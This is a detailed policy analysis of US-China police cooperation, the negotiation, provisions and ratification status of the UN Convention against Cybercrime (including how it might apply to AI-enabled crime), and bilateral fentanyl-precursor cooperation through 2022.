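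Elsewhere the two countries still seem to work side by side. In June, five months after Cambodia sent Chen to China, the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (2026) reported that FBI agents had entered raided compounds in Cambodia and collected evidence. In September an American team helped Madagascar close 13 compounds run by Chinese gangs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). Twelve days after that announcement, China's ministry announced its own first joint operation with Malagasy police, around the capital. Xinhua's account doesn't mention Americans, but the two operations may have raided the same buildings. China also started an international alliance against online fraud that month, with 46 founding members. By then the American team had frozen about $938 million in cryptocurrency.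 The two countries have no public agreement on how to divide money stolen from victims in both.

Some former FBI officers think the new contacts are a mistake. Jeff Crocker, a supervisor who retired in 2024, told Winter that visits to American facilities would be "great cover" for Chinese spies. Patel replied that the FBI vets its visitors and knows exactly who is coming. The FBI probably does know who is on the list, but vetting individual police officers is of limited use when the worry is about the ministry that employs them. The two police officers charged in the i-Soon case worked for the same ministry.

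Patel doesn't claim that catching fraudsters together will make China spy less. He told Winter that China and Russia "are not going to stop," and defended the contacts by pointing to their results for Americans. By his account, the arrests alone justify this cooperation, and he does not expect it to anchor wider cooperation.

Police cooperation hasn't faced a serious crisis yet, either. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times (2026) that such cooperation is not new and shrinks when Washington increases its pressure on China. He thinks it has now recovered and expanded from exchanging information to limited joint operations. The Dubai raid, like the hackers' arrests in 2015, came just before a summit, and both governments wanted good news.

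## How the UN cybercrime convention was negotiated

The FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security could work together against scam centres in Dubai without agreeing on a general definition of cybercrime. A treaty that obliges states to help each other's police needs such a definition, and UN members argued about it for years. Every government condemned cybercrime, but some meant attacks on computers, while others meant almost any crime committed with a computer, including speech that their laws prohibited.

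### The Budapest Convention and its opponents

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, already had a cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention, which it opened for signature in November 2001. Countries that join must outlaw a short list of acts, including breaking into computers, intercepting data, computer fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material. A common list matters because a state will often refuse to help investigate something that is legal at home. Members must also give their police powers to preserve and seize electronic evidence, and help each other at any hour.

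By 2025, 81 states had ratified the Budapest Convention, according to the encyclopedia article *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States joined in 2006, and other countries outside Europe can join if the existing members agree. Anjum (2025) writes in *Dispatch from Hanoi* that the convention has stronger human-rights safeguards than the later UN treaty, partly because of the European Court of Human Rights. However, that court has no authority over convention members such as the United States and Japan.

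Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022 but never joined its Budapest Convention on cybercrime. It objected above all to Article 32(b), which lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data agrees. If China were a member, police in Berlin could ask a German manager to open her company's files on a server in Shanghai, and the Chinese government might never find out. Russia prepared to sign in 2005 on the understanding that members might revise the article, but dropped the plan in 2008.

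China had no part in writing the Budapest Convention, and Article 32(b) of the convention would allow what China's 2018 law on giving evidence to foreign authorities forbids. China is neither a member nor an observer, and it has consistently backed Russian attempts to start a UN treaty, according to the research project EU Cyber Direct. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Towards a UN-Centric Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) describes a UN-based treaty as China's primary objective.

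### The vote of December 2019

Russia circulated its own draft convention at the UN in 2017. In November 2018 a committee of the General Assembly passed Russia's first resolution on cybercrime by 85 votes to 55, with 29 abstentions. Every country that the think tank New America had classed as favouring a global, open internet voted against it, according to its *Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN* (2018).

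On December 27, 2019, the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian resolution to set up a committee that would write a cybercrime treaty. China voted yes and the United States voted no, according to the voting record of *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019). The 79 supporters were only 41% of the UN's members, but they included India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Senegal, Serbia and Sri Lanka voted yes although they already belonged to the Budapest Convention, so a yes vote did not necessarily mean hostility to that older treaty.

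The United States argued that a new treaty would undermine cooperation that already worked. Washington and its allies also suspected that Russia wanted other countries' help with censorship and surveillance. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital-rights groups, had called the proposal a threat to human rights in an open letter a month earlier, according to CircleID (2019).

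In May 2021 the Assembly set the rules for the talks. According to the United Nations, it voted 88 to 42, with 32 abstentions, for a Brazilian amendment requiring a two-thirds majority on matters of substance if the committee could not reach consensus. The rule mattered because in 2019 Russia's side had won 79 of the 139 yes and no votes, or 57%, which was enough to start negotiations but 14 votes short of the two-thirds needed to impose a text. The 60 opponents could have blocked a text but not passed one of their own.

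The first session opened in New York on February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The talks continued, and after the second session the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC, 2022) reported that states had found more common ground than expected. The third session began on August 29, the same month China broke off police cooperation with the United States over Taiwan. The UN talks therefore proved more durable than the bilateral police work, but attending them required little of states, and none had to hand over a suspect.

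### A short list of crimes or a long one

Governments had set out their positions before the first session, in the United Nations' *Compilation of views submitted by Member States* (2021). In its submission, the United States distinguished cyber-dependent crimes, such as spreading malicious software, which could not exist without computers, from cyber-enabled crimes, which are older offences committed with a computer. It wanted the treaty to cover the main cyber-dependent crimes, and to include cyber-enabled ones only where the computer greatly increased the scope, speed or damage of the crime, or the offender's anonymity.

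This produced a short list: illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data or systems, trafficking in passwords and card data, child sexual abuse material, fraud and copyright infringement. Ordinary criminal law could deal with the rest. Switzerland wanted to keep offences about online content to a minimum, and Britain wanted none that undermined freedom of expression.

China proposed covering similar attacks on computers, but it also suggested that the treaty might list extortion, fraud, pornography, copyright infringement, and using the internet to incite terrorism or "disseminate harmful information". China wanted states to be able to cooperate against unlisted crimes too, so that the treaty would be "flexible and forward-looking" enough to cope with new technology. It also wanted to punish suppliers who develop and sell criminal tools and data. This was sensible, and the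 American list also covered some of that trade.

The difficult part of the negotiations was "harmful information". In January 2023 China proposed making it a crime to spread false information that could cause serious social disorder. Russia's 2021 draft included offences of extremism and incitement to subversive activities. If the treaty had included such offences, China could have cited them when asking an American company to identify a user who had posted a rumour that American law protects.

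China and Russia gave way on the list of crimes. The final list leaves out the speech offences they wanted, and Cuba complained on the last day that the treaty did not cover terrorism, hate messages or the use of technology to overthrow the state. Negotiators also dropped copyright infringement, even though the United States and China had both asked to include it.

But police can also use the treaty to collect evidence of crimes that fall outside its definition of cybercrime. The United States had asked for powers to obtain and share electronic evidence of "any type of crime", since even a murder investigation may depend on phone records. Walker and Oliveira (2024) report in *The Final Call* that most governments accepted a wide scope from early on. Canada and New Zealand led an unsuccessful effort to narrow it. Under the final text, states can ask each other for electronic evidence of any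 crime punishable by at least four years in prison, which is a narrower scope than the United States had requested. Much of the later criticism was that even this scope was too broad.

Neither the United States nor China proposed limits on its own hackers. China wanted the treaty to cover crimes by "individuals or criminal groups", and the United States wanted to leave wider questions of cybersecurity to other UN forums. Oman came closer to addressing hacking by states when it wrote that countries should not use power and water networks to settle accounts. The treaty would help against a state contractor such as i-Soon only if China agreed to treat the company as a criminal.

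### Control over data and the right to refuse

China wanted the treaty to affirm sovereignty and non-interference. In its submission, it opposed police collecting data directly from companies or individuals abroad in breach of the other country's law, which amounts to rejecting Article 32(b). It still wanted evidence to move quickly, through rapid contacts between authorities and electronic transfer of documents, as long as governments controlled every exchange. Under its proposal, internet companies would have to keep records and help the police or face penalties.

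Russia and China largely got what they wanted on sovereignty over data. The UN treaty has an article protecting sovereignty and no equivalent of the Budapest Convention's Article 32(b), although that article still applies among the convention's members.

China's submission refers to due process and the "legitimate rights of individuals and entities", and does not contain the words "human rights". Britain wanted states to be able to refuse requests for help that involved political offences or were meant to persecute people for their race, religion or other protected characteristics. The United States also wanted protection for privacy and civil liberties, but "in the context of existing domestic frameworks". American negotiators were presumably thinking of their own courts, but the same wording offers much less protection in a country where judges obey the ruling party.

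The committee was due to finish in February 2024 but could not agree. Canada, on behalf of 66 states and the European Union, proposed a clause stating that nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights. New Zealand proposed that a state could refuse another state's request for help if it had substantial grounds to believe the request was meant to punish someone for reasons such as their sex, race, religion, nationality or political opinions. Both proposals ended up in the final text.

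The convention lets a state refuse a request made to punish someone for their political opinions, but negotiators did not adopt a Costa Rican proposal to allow refusal for political offences as well. The difference matters when someone leaks government documents as a protest, because the requesting state can claim that it is pursuing the person for the leak and not for any opinion. The 2000 legal assistance agreement between the United States and China gives more protection in such cases because it has an exception for political offences.

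By the summer of 2024, Russia was complaining that the treaty it had started was "oversaturated with human rights safeguards", according to *UN approves its 1st treaty targeting cybercrime*. When the last session opened, Russia reserved its position on the entire text (Russian Federation, 2024).

### The argument over the title

Russia's 2017 draft had "cybercrime" in its title, but Russia later insisted on "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes", the phrase used in the 2019 resolution. The United States replied that everyone already understood the term "cybercrime", according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*.

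The disputed terms differ in scope. "Cybercrime" suggests an attack on a computer, while the Russian phrase also covers using a phone to organise an illegal demonstration. Walker and Oliveira point out that information and communications technology can include radio, television and satellites. They worry that the broader term, which the treaty uses in its definitions, could let governments bring social media posts and private messages back into the treaty's scope.

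The chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria, found a compromise title that used both terms. It begins with "United Nations Convention against Cybercrime" and continues with a long subtitle about "certain crimes" committed through information and communications technology systems. She was adjusting the punctuation between the two parts as late as the final afternoon. The Americans got the short name that people would use, but Russia still refused to endorse the title.

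Russia and the United States also disagreed about what kind of treaty it was. In July, Russia described the text as the world's first treaty on information security. In its 2021 submission, the United States had asked negotiators to keep cybersecurity out of the treaty and write a practical instrument for police and prosecutors.

### Iran's seven votes

On August 8, 2024, the chair asked the committee to adopt the text by consensus. Iran objected and called seven votes to delete parts of it. The transcript in Digital Watch's *(16th meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024) gives the results:

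| What Iran wanted to delete | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(2): the treaty does not permit suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| "And without right" in Article 14(1), on child sexual abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| Article 14(3): states may limit that offence to images or to material about real people | 51 | 94 | 10 |
| "And without right" in Article 16(1), on sharing intimate images without consent | 38 | 99 | 13 |
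| Article 16(3), on legal age and intimate images | 34 | 99 | 19 |
| Article 24: conditions and safeguards on police powers | 10 | 110 | 30 |
| Article 40(22): refusing help with discriminatory requests | 25 | 109 | 17 |

Russia then said that a technical problem had prevented it from recording its vote to delete Article 24, which contained the main limits on police powers. Its vote would have brought the total in favour to 11, which was still very little support.

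Iran did better on the articles about children and intimate images, where countries did not simply divide as they had in 2019. The phrase "without right" protects people with a lawful reason to handle illegal images, such as a detective keeping evidence. Iran objected to it, arguing that nobody has a right to exploit a child. Nigeria backed two of the proposed deletions on child abuse material because the text conflicted with its laws and values.

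In its *Explanation of Position* (2024), Iran gave technical grounds for trying to remove the human-rights clauses. It argued that the UN's existing treaties on corruption and organised crime had no such provisions, and that including them would make police cooperation political. The argument has some force, since nearly every UN member has joined those treaties. But corruption and organised crime are much less likely than cybercrime to involve something a person has written online.

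Iran had also argued that whoever proposed a disputed text should have to call the vote on it. The chair ruled that Iran had to propose deletions, each of which would need two-thirds of the votes. If keeping Article 14(3) had required two-thirds instead, its supporters would have needed 97 votes, but only 94 states voted to keep it. The human-rights clauses would have survived under either rule.

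Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty* names Russia, India, Sudan, Venezuela, Syria, North Korea and Libya among the states that voted to delete Article 6(2). The list is incomplete, so China's absence from it doesn't show how China voted. Iran lost all seven votes but let the committee adopt the text despite its remaining reservations. The General Assembly adopted the text without a vote on December 24, 2024.

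### Why Washington joined, and why critics objected

By then the United States had good reasons to prefer this text to the one Russia had proposed. Its list of crimes resembled the Budapest Convention's, and it kept the safeguards. An American vote against the treaty would not have stopped it anyway, because the other side already had enough votes.

In November 2024, American officials told reporters that supporting the treaty would give the United States a role in updating it and in shaping how countries applied it. They also expected more countries to respond to American arrest warrants, according to The Record's *Controversial UN cybercrime treaty clears final hurdle before full vote*. The administration worried that China and other governments might use the treaty against their opponents. It promised to expose abuses and urged countries to refuse requests from governments that violated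 the treaty's human-rights protections.

Even as it supported the UN treaty, the United States called the Budapest Convention the "gold standard" and warned that it might not ratify the new treaty until other signatories had put meaningful legal protections in place, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The U.S. and UN Cybercrime Convention*. Washington could therefore join the consensus without committing to answer any Chinese requests.

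Industry had become more hostile as the talks went on. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies that includes Microsoft and Meta, called the first full draft in 2023 "a good basis on which to work", but asked for significant changes. By November 2024 its lead negotiator, Nick Ashton-Hart, was telling The Record that Washington should at least have abstained. He feared that governments would misuse the rules on sharing personal data and prosecute security researchers. A researcher looking for a flaw may do the same things as a thief, and the difference can depend on permission and intent. Ashton-Hart thought the threat of prosecution was a particularly serious problem for AI, because the safety of AI systems may depend even more on researchers' work.

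Human-rights groups mostly opposed the treaty throughout. In October 2024 the Global Network Initiative, whose members include companies and rights groups, urged governments not to support it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected that the treaty makes most investigative powers mandatory but lets each state decide how to apply the safeguards. The UN's human-rights office (OHCHR) was more open to the idea of a treaty. The office wrote in its *Submission of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2024) that a convention could reduce impunity by bringing national laws closer together.

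The Canadian and New Zealand clauses both came after the 2023 draft, and Iran considered them important enough to fight over, so The Record's report that governments had changed little since that draft is too harsh. The EFF's objection is harder to answer. A government that wants to misuse the treaty can pass the required laws and appoint judges who approve every request. Tennant, of GI-TOC, considers the rights groups' concerns legitimate but suspects that big technology companies may partly want to avoid regulation and protect their profits.

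The governments also postponed part of the argument about what cybercrime is. Russia had wanted a protocol, a supplementary agreement that could add more crimes. Ecuador, South Africa and others thought it was too soon to discuss one. The General Assembly nevertheless told the committee to negotiate a protocol, and in 2026 governments began submitting views on what it should cover. They disagreed again about which acts to make crimes, according to CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*.

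## What the UN cybercrime convention requires and who has joined

The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* requires its members to outlaw certain acts, give their police powers over electronic evidence, and use those powers on each other's behalf. It has not yet taken effect because it needs 40 ratifications. As of December 4, 2026, it had 96 signatories but only three ratifications, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). China has signed, and the United States has not.

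### The offences and the evidence

The convention requires members to criminalise attacks on computers: breaking in (Article 7), intercepting private data (8), damaging or deleting data (9) and seriously hindering a system (10). They must also outlaw the trade in hacking tools and stolen passwords (11), forgery and fraud by computer (12 and 13), child sexual abuse material (14), grooming (15), sharing intimate images without consent (16) and laundering the proceeds of crime (17). Companies must be liable for taking part (18), and accomplices must be punished (19).

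The convention does not list extortion as an offence. A gang that encrypts a hospital's files commits the offences in Articles 7, 9 and 10, and probably fraud under Article 13 if the hospital pays, because the hospital loses money through a dishonest change to its data. But if a gang only copied patient records and threatened to publish them, police would have to rely on the offence of breaking into the system, or on the convention's separate rule for serious crimes.

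That rule requires members to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which Article 2(h) defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A crime that judges usually punish with a fine can therefore qualify. The definition doesn't specify which country's law counts. A government could also make an offence qualify by raising its maximum sentence from three years to four.

Articles 25 to 30 list the domestic powers that police must have. Police must be able to order a company to preserve data for up to 90 days at a time without yet handing it over. They must also be able to order people to produce data, search computers, and monitor traffic and messages as they are sent.

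### Supplying or misusing an AI model

None of the convention's offences mentions AI. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) points out that the convention is technologically neutral, so it can apply to a crime committed with AI if the act meets the usual definition of the offence. Using an AI agent to break into a network is still illegal access. Cloning a manager's voice to make a clerk transfer money fits the fraud article, which covers deception through a computer system.

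Supplying a model is harder to fit under the convention. Article 11 applies to a program "designed or adapted primarily" for the offences in Articles 7 to 10, and the supplier must also intend it to be used for one of them. A person who trains an open-weight model on malware and sells it to extortion gangs seems to meet both conditions. A company that releases a general-purpose model meets neither, even if a few customers misuse it. Someone who strips out a model's guardrails and posts the result online for free, supposedly for research, falls between these cases. A prosecutor would have to prove that hacking was the main purpose of the change, which would be difficult because removing the guardrails also makes the model answer requests unrelated to hacking.

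Under Article 11(3), states can also decline to punish the supply of hacking programs, but they must still punish the sale of passwords and similar credentials. A ban on selling stolen logins for an AI service would therefore have a firmer legal basis than a ban on supplying a model built for hacking.

The article doesn't cover models adapted for other harms, such as designing a pathogen. Police could still share electronic evidence about a planned biological attack, since almost any country would treat that as a serious crime. Article 4 also requires members to apply offences from other UN treaties they have joined when people commit them by computer. Sexual deepfakes of adults probably fall outside Article 16, which protects a "visual recording" that was private when made. No article requires AI developers to install guardrails or report misuse, though these measures are much of what the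 Brookings and Tsinghua scholars want the two governments to discuss.

### A ransomware attack on a hospital

Suppose the United States and China have both ratified the convention. A gang in Chengdu uses a Chinese AI model to write malware and haggle with victims in fluent English. The gang encrypts the records of a hospital in Ohio, and the FBI traces its commands to a rented server in Shenzhen.

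The FBI would start with the network set up under Article 41, which requires every member to have a contact point available at all hours to give immediate assistance, including data needed to avert an emergency. An emergency means a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, and a hospital without its records could probably show such a risk. The article sets no deadline for answering requests.

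The Americans would then send a preservation request, in which they would have to name the offence, summarise the facts, identify the data and promise to send a formal request later. China would have to get the hosting company to keep the data for at least 60 days. This is one of the most useful duties in the convention, because companies routinely delete logs and a formal request can take months. If the logs showed that the gang had connected through a company in a third member country, China would also have to quickly disclose enough traffic data to identify that company.

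One country's central authority would send the formal request to the other's. It could ask for the contents of the server, the customer's payment records and the gang's conversations with the AI model. Article 27(a) lets police order any person in their territory to produce data, so it wouldn't matter much if a court doubted that an AI company counts as a "service provider". If the gang had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no company would have logs to provide.

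China could lawfully decline at several points:

| Stage | What China would owe | When it could decline or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency call (Article 41) | Help at any hour, or help in arranging it | No list of grounds, but the contact point acts directly only if Chinese law and practice allow |
| Preserving data (42) | Keep it for at least 60 days | Harm to sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests; Chinese law would forbid the step in a similar domestic case; the request aims to persecute someone |
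| Tracing the connection (43) | Enough traffic data to find the next company | The same grounds as for preservation |
| Search and handover (40 and 44) | The "widest measure" of assistance | The same grounds, and also: the act is not a crime in China; the matter is trivial; other provisions offer the same help; the request is faulty; granting it would conflict with Chinese rules on legal assistance or personal data (36); China's own investigation comes first |
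| Live monitoring (45 and 46) | An effort to help | Domestic law or procedure does not allow it |
| Extradition (37) | Consideration under Chinese law | The act is not a crime in both countries; Chinese law bars it, as it does for citizens; the request aims to persecute someone |
| Freezing the ransom (50) | Trace and freeze the money | The grounds for refusing evidence, and also: too little evidence, or evidence that arrives too late; the sum is trivial |

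Most of these grounds wouldn't help China much in this case. Attacking a hospital's computers is a crime in both countries, and Article 35(3) prevents a state from objecting that its law uses a different name for the crime. The "essential interests" ground matters most because the state that receives the request decides for itself whether those interests are at risk. If one of the hackers also sold stolen emails to a state security bureau, as the i-Soon contractors allegedly did, Chinese officials could call the server a security matter. They would first have to consult the Americans and give a reason, which could be a single word.

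Under Article 63, the United States could then take the dispute to arbitration, and eventually to the International Court of Justice. But a state can exempt itself from that procedure when it joins, and all three countries that have ratified the convention did so.

If China handed over the files, the FBI could use them only for the case named in its request, unless China agreed to other uses. The suspects would stay in China, because Chinese law forbids extraditing citizens. Under Article 37(11), China would have to submit the case to its own prosecutors if the United States asked. Those prosecutors could drop it, as long as they treated it like a comparable domestic case. This duty applies only when nationality is the sole reason for refusing extradition, so it wouldn't apply to the United States if an American court refused to extradite a Chinese suspect for fear of an unfair trial.

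The same rules would protect American officials if the gang were in Ohio and the hospital in Chengdu. An American judge needs probable cause, meaning solid grounds to suspect a crime, before ordering a company to hand over the contents of someone's emails. A Chinese request with too few facts to meet that standard would fail even if nobody in Washington distrusted China's motives.

Under Article 40(7), states that already have a legal-assistance treaty keep using it in place of most of Article 40's detailed rules, unless they agree otherwise. The United States and China have had such an agreement since 2000, so its grounds for refusal, including the exception for political offences, would probably govern any handover of evidence. For these two countries, the convention would mainly add the contact point, fast preservation, the tracing rule, and the duty to consider prosecuting a citizen at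 home. The FBI has had no legal right to any of these, however good its officers' relations with China's Ministry of Public Security are now.

### Signatures and ratifications

The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on October 25, 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a historic step toward a safer digital world, according to Global Issues' *Sixty-five nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025). The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* lists 72 signatures dated to the two days of the ceremony, including those of China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The State Department said at the time that the United States was still reviewing the treaty.

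Several American allies that did not sign in Hanoi have signed since, including Germany in June 2026 and Canada in July. Thirteen states, including India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway, signed within four days in September, according to the Dutch government's record of the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States had not signed by December 4. The convention closes for signature on December 31, but Article 64 lets any state accede later, which has the same legal effect as signing and ratifying.

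China has not ratified the convention. Its legislature had an opportunity on November 6, when, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), it ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization and passed a law against cross-border corruption. Xinhua did not list the cybercrime convention among the items. Russia, which proposed the convention, is also late to ratify it. In August, Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reported that the government would send the convention to parliament by the end of the year and that Russia would attach reservations, which exclude or change the effect of particular articles.

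Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention, all between February and April 2026. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, so 37 more are needed. The 18 European Union members that have signed could supply nearly half of those, though the EU's own ratification would not count as an extra one.

Even these three states have limited their obligations, so the rules already differ between them. Qatar rejected Articles 14 to 16, on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, because it considers them incompatible with Islamic law and its social values. Azerbaijan will punish unauthorised access only if the intruder gets past security measures and has a dishonest purpose, and damage to data only if the harm is serious. Vietnam, which hosted the ceremony, declared that the convention has no direct effect in its law and that Vietnam will apply it on the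 basis of cooperation agreements and reciprocity.

### Human-rights objections and the replies

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, opposed the convention two days before the ceremony. FDD's *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025) calls it a platform for authoritarian ideas about controlling the internet and warns that Russia could use its vague definitions and duties of assistance to "force Washington to acquiesce". The warning overstates the danger to the United States. American officials could refuse a political request by citing the persecution ground, the act's legality in America, or essential interests, and a reservation would keep the dispute out of court.

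A better objection is that the convention may not protect people when both governments want to cooperate. The persecution clause in Article 40(22) removes the duty to help, but it doesn't forbid helping. Suppose a blogger flees to a neighbouring country, and her own government requests her messages under a law against insulting the state, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The neighbour can obtain the messages, hand them over, and keep the procedure secret from her at the other government's request. Article 6(2) should rule this out, since under it nothing in the convention permits the suppression of free expression. But the convention has no court or inspector she could complain to, and Article 24 requires independent review only "as appropriate" under the neighbour's own law.

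Defenders are right that those two governments could have done this without a treaty, but the convention would give them a standard form and a contact point for it, and would make it look more respectable.

CEPA, another Washington think tank, objects that the UN treaty lacks the Budapest Convention's due process and rule-of-law requirements, though it also reports Brussels's reply that the new treaty complements the old one. The texts differ less than CEPA implies. The UN treaty requires proportionality and respect for human rights law, and Meduza notes that the Budapest Convention also requires members to be able to intercept messages. The more important difference is who applies the safeguards, since the UN treaty's signatories include North Korea.

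Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) accepts that democracies removed problematic crimes from the text and won "at least a basis for guardrails against abuse", but finds it shocking that they would support the result. The treaty gives security researchers little protection. Article 11 protects authorised testing, but researchers who find a flaw without permission must rely on domestic law, because Article 53 only suggests that states recognise such work.

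Supporters in law enforcement reply that the convention could reach countries outside the Budapest Convention, including China, Russia, Vietnam and Cambodia. Criminals can rent servers or run scam compounds there, so police need some procedure for dealing with those countries. UNODC, the UN crime office that serves as the convention's secretariat and trains police, says the text includes human-rights safeguards and adapts older methods of investigation to digital evidence. Whether the convention does more good than harm depends heavily on how often governments refuse bad requests, which nobody will know until it is in force.

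### The missing rules and the proposed protocol

The Conference of the States Parties is meant to oversee all this, and it must hold its first meeting within a year of the convention taking effect. In January 2026 governments tried to agree on its rules of procedure and failed. According to Anjum and Abdalla, the main dispute was about outside groups, including how long their accreditation should last, when they may speak and whether they may refer to particular countries. A rights group that couldn't name the country would have trouble reporting the case of the blogger in the example. Informal talks have continued on the basis of a Mexican proposal, but outsiders have been told little about them.

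Negotiations on the proposed protocol on further crimes will begin in Vienna in January 2027, a Russian foreign ministry official told the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Russia's UN ambassador had already told the Security Council in August that a protocol was needed to keep terrorists from using new technologies, RAPSI also reported.

China's proposal, as Anjum and Abdalla describe it, would add terrorism, extortion, online gambling and intellectual property offences, among others. The extortion offence would fill a gap. China also wants to punish people who intentionally use AI to spread false information, which repeats much of its failed 2023 proposal on false information but adds the reference to AI. It also proposes making companies liable for providing advertising, payment or technical support when they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. If "technical support"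 includes access to an AI model, a careless developer could be liable, which Article 11 doesn't currently allow.

Russia would go further, adding offences of extremism, public disorder and criminal use of AI, some offences about historical content, and a catch-all for other harmful acts committed by computer. In Just Security, Alexander Seger, who for years ran the secretariat of the Budapest Convention's committee, traces this approach to Russian security doctrine, which has treated control of what citizens read as part of national security since at least 2000. The EU wants evidence of a gap before anyone adds an offence, and Britain, Norway and New Zealand take similar positions.

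The proposals show that governments can all condemn AI misuse but mean different things by the term. The legal argument for the more cautious proposals is stronger, because existing offences already cover most crimes in which AI is only a tool.

The convention's rules make a quick protocol unlikely. Under Article 62, the Conference can consider adopting one only when the convention has at least 60 member states, and it now has three. A protocol would need consensus or, as a last resort, two-thirds of the votes, and it would bind only the members that joined it. According to a Lawfare article, Russia and its allies are unlikely to find enough support, but Europe and preferably the United States would have to resist forcefully. The United States can still argue its case in the drafting committee, which answers to the General Assembly, but it would have no vote in the Conference unless it joins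 the convention.

### If only one of the two countries belongs

The convention requires members to cooperate only with each other. If China ratified it and the United States stayed out, neither China nor the FBI would have any duty under it to help the other. An American investigator who needed a server in Shenzhen preserved would have to rely on the 2000 agreement, contacts in the new working groups and whatever goodwill existed at the time.

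Article 27(b) of the convention requires members to be able to order any company offering services in their territory, wherever it is based, to provide information identifying its customers. An American AI firm with customers in Vietnam could therefore still face such an order without any American official being involved.

The larger effect would be in third countries. Cambodia has signed the convention and has no extradition treaty with the United States. If Cambodia ratified, Article 37(5) would allow it to use the convention as a legal basis for extraditing suspects to other members. If the United States were also a member, its prosecutors would at least have a treaty to cite when seeking the extradition of someone like Chen Zhi of Prince Group. China needs this provision less because it already has an extradition treaty with Cambodia. The United Arab Emirates, where the joint Dubai arrests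 took place, had not signed by the end of September, and those arrests succeeded without the convention.

If both countries joined, the convention would offer some protection for cooperation in a crisis. Article 67 requires a year's notice to withdraw, so China could not lawfully suspend all cooperation immediately, the way it suspended bilateral police work in 2022. It could, however, remain a member and repeatedly refuse requests on security grounds.

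## Drug precursors and the effect of political crises

The United States and China have exchanged intelligence on drugs through a formal arrangement since 2002. Since 2019 they have cooperated against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 50 times as strong as heroin, suspended that cooperation, and resumed it. This makes fentanyl a better test of how durable cooperation is than the cyber talks, which ended after two years.

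### From Chinese chemicals to American users

Most illegal fentanyl in the United States starts as industrial chemicals in China. Brokers sell these chemicals, known as precursors, to Mexican criminal groups, which make the drug and smuggle it north. In testimony published by Brookings (2024), Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies illegal economies at Brookings, described Chinese sellers who advertise in Spanish, boast that they can clear Mexican customs and include instructions for making fentanyl. She estimates that the whole precursor trade is probably worth only tens of millions of dollars because the chemicals are so cheap.

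Chinese money launderers help Mexican cartels pay precursor sellers. In one method, a cartel's associate loses a bag of cash at a casino in Vancouver while a partner wins in Macau and pays the sellers, so no cash has to cross the Pacific.

The two governments disagree about whether sellers of fentanyl precursors have broken any law, though they largely agree on who the offenders are. *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026) cites a State Department statement that it has no evidence of Beijing deliberately directing drug shipments to the United States. Inkstick points out that heroin was illegal in both countries when American and Chinese police jointly dismantled a heroin network in 2003. Many fentanyl precursors, by contrast, also have legitimate uses, and China has long said that it cannot prosecute the sale of chemicals it has not "scheduled", or placed under legal control.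 In 2021 its embassy in Washington said that China had found no scheduled precursors going to Mexico. The Diplomat (2022) called this false, but even if it were true, it would not cover the unscheduled chemicals that make up much of the trade.

### The 2019 ban and the 2022 suspension

Until 2019, Chinese sellers mostly mailed finished fentanyl to American dealers. If China banned one version, a chemist could alter the molecule slightly and sell the new version legally. On May 1, 2019, China closed this gap by controlling all fentanyl-type drugs, which it defined by their chemical structure. Washington had wanted this for years. According to Felbab-Brown, Beijing expected lower tariffs from Trump in return, and later expected Biden to ease the strategic competition.

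Neither side got what it wanted. According to the online magazine Domino Theory, the American street price rose sharply and deaths fell for several months. But the sellers switched to precursors, Mexican groups took over the manufacturing, and deaths rose again. China kept its promise but did not get the concessions it expected.

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department sanctioned the Chinese police's forensic science institute and China's national narcotics laboratory, which both worked on drug control, over alleged abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Officials told Semafor this was a major turning point. Felbab-Brown says China had lost interest in meaningful cooperation by the end of 2021.

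China formally suspended counternarcotics cooperation with the United States on August 5, 2022, three days after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The suspension was one of eight countermeasures announced by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry also cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended climate talks, legal assistance in criminal cases, work against transnational crime and the return of illegal immigrants. China wanted to punish the United States over Taiwan, and none of its stated reasons concerned drugs. The US government wanted to keep drug control separate from such disputes. Rahul Gupta, Biden's drug-policy director, called the visit a "pretext", the South China Morning Post reported.

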